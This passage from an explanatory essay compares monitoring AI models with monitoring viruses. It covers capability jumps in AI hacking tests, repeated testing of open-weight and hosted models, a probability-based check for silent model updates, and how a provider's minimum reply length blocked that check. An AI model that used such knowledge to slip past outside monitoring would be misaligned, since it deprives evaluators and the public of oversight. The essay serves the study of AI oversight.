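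The forecast covers when a known ability will spread, not when a new one will appear. AI abilities sometimes rise in small steps, rather like antigenic drift, and sometimes jump. AISI describes the advances by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 as some of the largest it had seen on long simulated attacks. Model names don't indicate the size of a change. Kimi's score on Moonshot's hacking test, for example, more than doubled between versions 3 and 3.1. Part of that jump may come from the test, because a steady rise in ability can look sudden if most of the tasks are about equally hard.

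### Exact copies, repeated tests and withdrawal

AI monitors have some advantages over disease monitors even when a release comes as a surprise. For example, different laboratories can repeat a disputed result on exact copies of an open-weight model, whereas a virus can mutate while a laboratory grows it.

Repeated testing is less exact for a hosted model. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks, and the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating, partly because the computers process many customers' requests together. Averaging the results deals with this fluctuation. Hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Only 164 of the 710 services that answered the researchers on OpenRouter returned the necessary probabilities, but an evaluator could monitor all 164 for roughly $23 a year. Providers could make such monitoring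 harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there.

The greatest advantage of a hosted model is that its company can withdraw it, whereas health agencies could not withdraw the Delta variant of the coronavirus. A company can take down a dangerous model or restore an earlier version within hours, provided that someone notices the problem and the company is willing to lose the business. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology. Such a rule can stop a developer from publishing a model's weights but can't retrieve them afterwards.

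Whether AI is easier to monitor than a virus therefore depends on what has changed:

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Misuse technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change have a date and a known maker? | Usually for a new model, often not for an update | For the original, but not for many copies | Rarely |
| Can outsiders test it before the public is exposed? | Yes, if the company gives them access and time | Only if they get access before publication | Usually not, because criminals use it first |
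| How fast can it spread? | Worldwide in a day | Worldwide in a day, then through altered copies | From one group to another, or at once if someone posts it |
| Can anyone withdraw it? | The company can | No | No, though developers and victims can block it |
| Is it easier to monitor than a virus? | Yes, with outside access and notice of updates | Easier to study, but harder to contain | No |

Misuse techniques are the closest parallel to viruses because they often spread from one criminal group to another and may reach some countries first, so a bank in one country can warn banks elsewhere. But criminals also read the warnings and can change their methods immediately, whereas a virus can evade a new vaccine only after a useful copying error occurs. If a bank tells customers to distrust callers who claim to be a grandchild in jail, scammers can pretend to be a nephew in hospital the same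 afternoon.
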